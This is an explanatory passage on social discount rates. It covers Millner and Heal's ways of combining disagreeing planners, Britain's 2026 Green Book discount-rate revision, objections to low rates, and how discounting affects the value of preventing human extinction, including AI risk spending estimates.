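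Suppose that a patient planner multiplies next year's value by 0.99 and an impatient one by 0.95 (a δ of 1.0% and 5.3%). Each has a 2.5% chance per year of switching to the other's view, so switches happen about once in 40 years. For the first year ahead, both planners use their own factors. For the second, the patient planner expects to use 0.99 with a probability of 97.5% and 0.95 with a probability of 2.5%, which averages 0.989. The impatient planner's average is 0.951. Every further year brings another chance to switch. Eventually a planner's starting view has almost no effect on which view they will hold, and the weights that both planners put on future years shrink at the same rate.

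That rate is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

| | To the patient view | To the impatient view |
|---|---|---|
| From the patient view | 0.99 × 0.975 | 0.99 × 0.025 |
| From the impatient view | 0.95 × 0.025 | 0.95 × 0.975 |

It equals 0.977, so the shared long-run δ is about 2.4%. The two planners' average yearly δ approaches this figure gradually.

| Years ahead | Patient planner's δ | Impatient planner's δ |
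|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 2.7% |

In the limit, the planners agree on the discount rate but still value a distant payoff differently. The patient planner gives wellbeing in 200 years 2.1 times as much weight as the impatient one, and that ratio stays the same from then on. But if neither could change views, the ratio at 200 years would be about 3,800.

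The patient planner makes a large concession to reach this agreement, cutting the weight on wellbeing in 100 years from 0.37 to 0.12. Whether that is reasonable depends on why people change their minds, which the model does not take into account. Someone who expects to learn from better arguments has a reason to defer to a future self. But a planner who thinks it unjust to discount the wellbeing of future people has little reason to do so now just because he or she may later care less about justice.

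The shared δ also depends on how likely planners are to change their views. It is 3.1% if each planner is equally likely to hold either view next year, and it approaches the patient planner's 1.0% as the chance of a change approaches zero. Millner states that the most patient view determines the long-run rate only in this special case.

There is no such compromise with η. If consumption grows, the lowest η determines the long-run rate, however often planners change their minds. In *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting*, the online appendix to the 2020 article, Millner gives an example with 2% growth. After 50 years, an η of 2 cuts the value of extra consumption to 0.13 of its present level, while an η of 0.05 leaves it at 0.95. This explains much of the rapid agreement in Millner's calibration to the survey. Almost all the disagreement that remains beyond 50 years is about δ.

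In a 2017 draft, Millner assumed 2% growth and found that the middle 90% of respondents' discount rates for payoffs 50 years away ranged from 1% to 7% if respondents never doubted their views. If they gave every view in the survey equal weight in future, the range shrank to between 3.2% and 3.3%. Few people are so open-minded, but Millner and Heal report that even one change of view in 40 years greatly narrows the range at medium and long maturities.

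Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, applied the idea to the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. They sorted the survey responses into ten groups and ran a modified version of Nordhaus's climate model with each group as the planner. When the groups had no doubt about their views, their estimates ranged from $3 to $459 a ton. With one change of view in 40 years, the range narrowed to between $27 and $126. Jaakkola and Millner warn that doubt can also increase disagreement, because two planners with different values of δ and η may favour the same carbon price until they allow for other views. In this version of the model, the long-run discount rate depends on the average δ, about 1.1% in the survey, and again on the lowest η.

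### Do the methods agree on very low rates?

Millner and Heal conclude that averaging, Feng and Ke's condition and non-dogmatism all require one or both normative parameters to be at or below the lowest value anyone recommends. Because the three approaches agree on this, they think anyone who wants higher long-run rates faces a heavy burden of proof.

The claim holds for Feng and Ke's δ and, if consumption grows, for the non-dogmatic η. It does not hold for averaging once the formulas are corrected. Suppose growth is 2% and three planners choose the following values:

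| Planner | δ | η | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 6% |
| B | 3% | 0.5 | 4% |
| C | 1% | 1 | 3% |

Averaging their valuations leads to C's rate of 3% in the long run, although C has neither the lowest δ nor the lowest η. Voting, which Millner and Heal leave out of their conclusion, gives the median δ at every maturity.

Averaging and non-dogmatism are not independent methods, because both add up terms that shrink at different speeds, and the term that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates. This makes the long-run rate very sensitive to who is in the group. Suppose 172 planners choose an η of 1 and one chooses zero, they all agree about δ, and they get equal weight. At 2% growth, the lone planner contributes about 4% of the group's valuation of a payoff in 100 years, 24% in 200 years and 70% in 300 years, so a procedure meant to respect every view gives one person most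 of the influence over the distant future.

The case for a discount rate that falls with maturity is stronger than the case for any particular low rate. If planners who disagree about the rate average their valuations using fixed weights, the combined rate must fall as payoffs move further into the future, whatever those weights are. How low it gets within a century or two depends on how many planners favour low rates and how much weight they receive.

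## What does a low long-run rate mean for public policy and for preventing human extinction?

### Britain's new discount rate

Since 2003, Britain has used discount rates that fall with maturity, as set out in the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging public projects. Until the autumn of 2026, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, where the standard schedule stopped. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the initial 3.5% consisted of 2 percentage points for growth, 0.5 for pure time preference (δ) and 1 for catastrophic risk.

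If a project's effects lasted more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation with δ set to zero. HM Treasury based this requirement on Stern's view that pure time preference is indefensible when a policy moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. The difference between the two results showed ministers how much the answer depended on δ.

In December 2025 the government asked two academics, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review these rules. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they recommended 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in that autumn's Budget and that ministers accepted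 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Ministers will now review the rate every five years.

The table shows what £1 million of future benefits is worth today under each schedule. The last row uses the lower rates that Freeman and Groom recommend for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits are largest in disasters.

| Schedule | In 30 years | In 100 years | In 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
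| Old | £356,000 | £50,800 | £27,400 |
| Old, with δ at zero | £412,000 | £77,400 | £45,500 |
| Recommended, standard projects | £412,000 | £77,800 | £44,600 |
| Recommended, social insurance | £640,000 | £339,000 | £281,000 |

For standard projects, the recommended rates raise the value of a benefit a century away by about half, to almost exactly what the old rules gave with δ at zero. The increase comes mainly from Freeman and Groom subtracting half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, which would leave people poor and make earlier investments more valuable. It doesn't reflect greater impartiality between generations, because they kept δ at 0.5%. They also cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5% and raised η from 1 to 1.25, so ηg hardly changed. This gives 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% before adding 1% for the risk of an average project.

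Freeman and Groom considered both market evidence and ethics. Inflation-linked government bonds yielded slightly over 2%, close to their estimate of the safe rate. The two approaches differed more on how much to add for risk, which was 0.5% under a welfare model and 1.9% based on market returns. A purely ethical calculation would have given about 2.4%, and a purely market-based one about 3.9%. Their 3% lies between the two, but they reached it by judgment, without using a formal rule like those Millner and Heal study for combining views. Their summary does not mention Millner and Heal.

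Freeman and Groom treat zero and 0.5% as the plausible values of δ. They choose 0.5% and recommend that officials stop repeating the calculation with δ at zero, because an appraisal should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This is simpler, but a list of undiscounted benefits does not show that a δ of 0.5% reduces the value of a benefit in 100 years by 39%, which ministers may want to know.

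Averaging the two views would barely affect the schedule. If planners with a δ of zero and planners with a δ of 0.5% have equal weight, their combined δ starts at 0.25% and is still 0.22% after a century. Disagreement about δ makes rates fall steeply only when it is as wide as it was among the economists in the 2014 survey.

Freeman and Groom base their falling rates on uncertainty about growth. They found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. The possibility of a long period of slow growth justifies a larger decline, and many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The mathematics is similar to averaging across planners, because the futures with the lowest rates dominate the average at long maturities. Evidence about growth can help set the weights on different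 futures, but no data can determine how much weight an ethical view deserves.

They recommend giving up fixed rates beyond 125 years and instead estimating directly how a project would affect people's wellbeing, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones. They suggest the same for nuclear decommissioning and for projects big enough to change the economy's growth.

### Does a low rate favour the young?

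The economist Maya Eden argues in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) that a discount rate below the market's implies a strong preference for the young over the old among people alive today. A government that uses such a rate may therefore be committing itself to that preference without realising it.

Suppose a woman of 35 can earn 5.5% a year, Nordhaus's rate. £1 invested now will be worth about £5 when she is 65, so she saves until £1 now and £5 then are worth the same to her. A government that respects her choice will also value them equally. Suppose it also discounts at Stern's 1.4%, so that £1 for a 65-year-old today counts as much as £1.52 for a 65-year-old in 30 years. It must then value £1 for the 35-year-old as much as £3.30 for a 65-year-old today. If it believes this, it should tax pensioners heavily to help people in their thirties.

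The objection is uncomfortable for anyone who wants Stern's rate but not that tax. It is much weaker against British policy. With a public rate of 3% and a market rate of 3.9%, £1 for the 35-year-old is worth as much, by the same calculation, as about £1.30 for the pensioner, which many people would accept.

According to a 2026 reply to Eden, the implication need not hold when people differ in more than age. Suppose rich savers pay for a project now and poorer people receive the benefits in 30 years. The government could accept a return of only 1.4%, without favouring anyone for being young, if it valued £1 for the poorer group at 3.3 times £1 for the richer group. With an η of 1.25, it would use that valuation if the poorer group had a little under two fifths of the richer group's income. This would justify accepting a low return on that project, but not using a low rate for projects that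 benefit the rich. Freeman and Groom would include such income differences in the estimate of benefits and leave the discount rate unchanged.

### Catastrophe as a reason to discount

The old British allowance for catastrophic risk was 1% a year. According to Freeman and Groom, it covered threats to humanity's existence, individual deaths and the chance that a project would become obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities", so it can't be read as an estimate of extinction risk. A 1% chance of extinction each year would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

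Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but gave a different reason for it, which is that most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well. They account for disasters separately, with an adjustment that lowers the discount rate, whereas the old allowance for disasters raised it. Both adjustments can make sense because they concern different kinds of disaster. A flood barrier is worth more than usual to people made poor by a war or pandemic, which lowers the rate, but it is worth nothing if everyone has died, which raises the rate.

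For projects such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is in serious trouble, Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% after 75 years. At these rates, a benefit a century away is worth more than four times as much as under their standard schedule. The lower rates strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, but the approach still measures the benefit as extra consumption for people who are alive to enjoy it.

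In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit object to hiding risk in a discount rate. They argue that an uncertain benefit should count for less because it is uncertain, and that its date doesn't matter in itself. A doubtful benefit next year may deserve a larger reduction than a nearly certain one in a century. Extinction risk is the strongest reason for a yearly deduction, since extinction would cancel almost every later benefit and the chance that it has happened grows with time. But deducting at a constant rate is correct only if the risk is the same every year.

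### What is survival worth?

Millner and Heal do not estimate the value of preventing extinction. They write mainly about marginal projects, which change consumption only slightly, and preventing extinction is not marginal. Their models also use consumption per person, which is undefined if no one is alive. And they set aside population ethics, the study of how to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist, so they take no position on whether it is a loss if future people are never born. Their only remark on extinction is that Stern's 0.1% is somewhat arbitrary.

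Their methods can still be applied to the question if we assume that future lives count. Suppose that wellbeing is the same every year while humanity survives, and that the chance of extinction each year is p. A year of wellbeing t years ahead gets a weight of e^(−δt) for pure time preference, multiplied by e^(−pt), the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it. Adding up all future years gives the value of survival:

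value of survival = 1 / (δ + p)

A year of world welfare is one year of wellbeing for everyone alive. Survival is worth 1,000 of these years if δ + p is 0.1%, and 67 if it is 1.5%.

The other part of the Ramsey rule, ηg, does not belong in this calculation, because it applies to small amounts of extra consumption, while extinction would take away people's whole lives. If growth makes those lives better, it raises the value of survival. An official who added an ηg of 4% to the 0.1% would value survival at only 24 years instead of 1,000.

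Suppose a policy lowers the probability of extinction this year by one percentage point without changing later risks. The table shows what this is worth to two planners and to a group that averages their valuations.

| | Value of survival, in years of world welfare | Value of the one-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with δ + p of 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Planner with δ + p of 1.5% | 67 | 0.67 |
| Average with equal weights | 533 | 5.3 |
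| Average with weights proportional to the rates | 125 | 1.25 |

Even the lowest figure is large, since it equals eight months of wellbeing for the whole world. But the two averages differ by a factor of more than four, although both lead to the same long-run rate, 0.1%. A very low rate in the distant future is therefore not enough to determine how much to spend on survival. The amount also depends on how soon the combined rate falls, which depends on the weights. Weights proportional to the rates give the patient planner only one sixteenth of the total weight, so each planner contributes 62.5 years to the average.

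The respondents to the 2014 survey are a more realistic group. If they all accept Stern's extinction risk, p, of 0.1% a year, each discounts future welfare at δ + p. The 38% who chose a δ of 0.1% or less then value survival at 500 years of world welfare or more, so the equally weighted average is at least 190 years. If the group votes, the median δ of 0.5% gives 167 years. Weights proportional to δ + p give 83 years. A cut of one percentage point in extinction risk is therefore worth at least 1.9 years of world welfare with equal weights, about 1.7 with voting and about 0.8 with proportional weights. The three valuations of survival are much closer together than the respondents' own, which range from 12 to 1,000 years.

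### Later risks and the case for prevention today

Saving humanity this year is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction stays at 0.1% for a century and then drops to 0.01%. Someone with a δ of zero would value survival at about 9,100 years, compared with 1,000 if the risk never dropped. With a δ of 1.5%, the drop would raise the value only from 62.5 years to 63. Patient planners therefore need to forecast risks centuries ahead, which nobody can do with any confidence, but impatient planners can largely ignore those risks.

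The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds this problem into a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. In the model, later events may wipe out the difference that an action makes today, and the yearly chance of such events works like a discount rate. Nobody knows that chance, so Tarsney averages over possible rates, and the low rates contribute most to the result. For example, a 1% probability that survival is worth 100,000 years adds 1,000 years to the average. Tarsney finds a robust case for longtermism if we maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world, that case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. People who distrust such bets have a reason to resist the conclusion, even if δ is zero.

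Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values safety by what people now alive would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose a programme lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance that a catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans. On average it saves 340,000 lives, which are worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life, a common American figure, without counting anyone not yet born.

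Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government cannot adopt the longtermist case as its policy, because doing so could require extreme sacrifices from present citizens. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what those citizens would accept, and they expect it to remove most of the risk that a stricter policy would. Their argument is the most useful one for a finance ministry, which can apply it without settling disagreements about δ or population ethics. The ministry would still have to estimate how much a programme would reduce the risk, and such estimates are mostly guesswork for threats that have never happened.

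The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He estimates that spending at least 1% of output a year to reduce the risk from AI can be worthwhile without counting future generations, though the right amount depends on how large the risk is and how well the money reduces it. Discounting matters less for people now alive than for humanity as a whole. Someone with 40 years left to live would value them as much as 39 undiscounted years with a δ of 0.1%, and as much as 30 with a δ of 1.5%. If the calculation also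 includes later generations, the choice of δ can again change the answer by a large factor.
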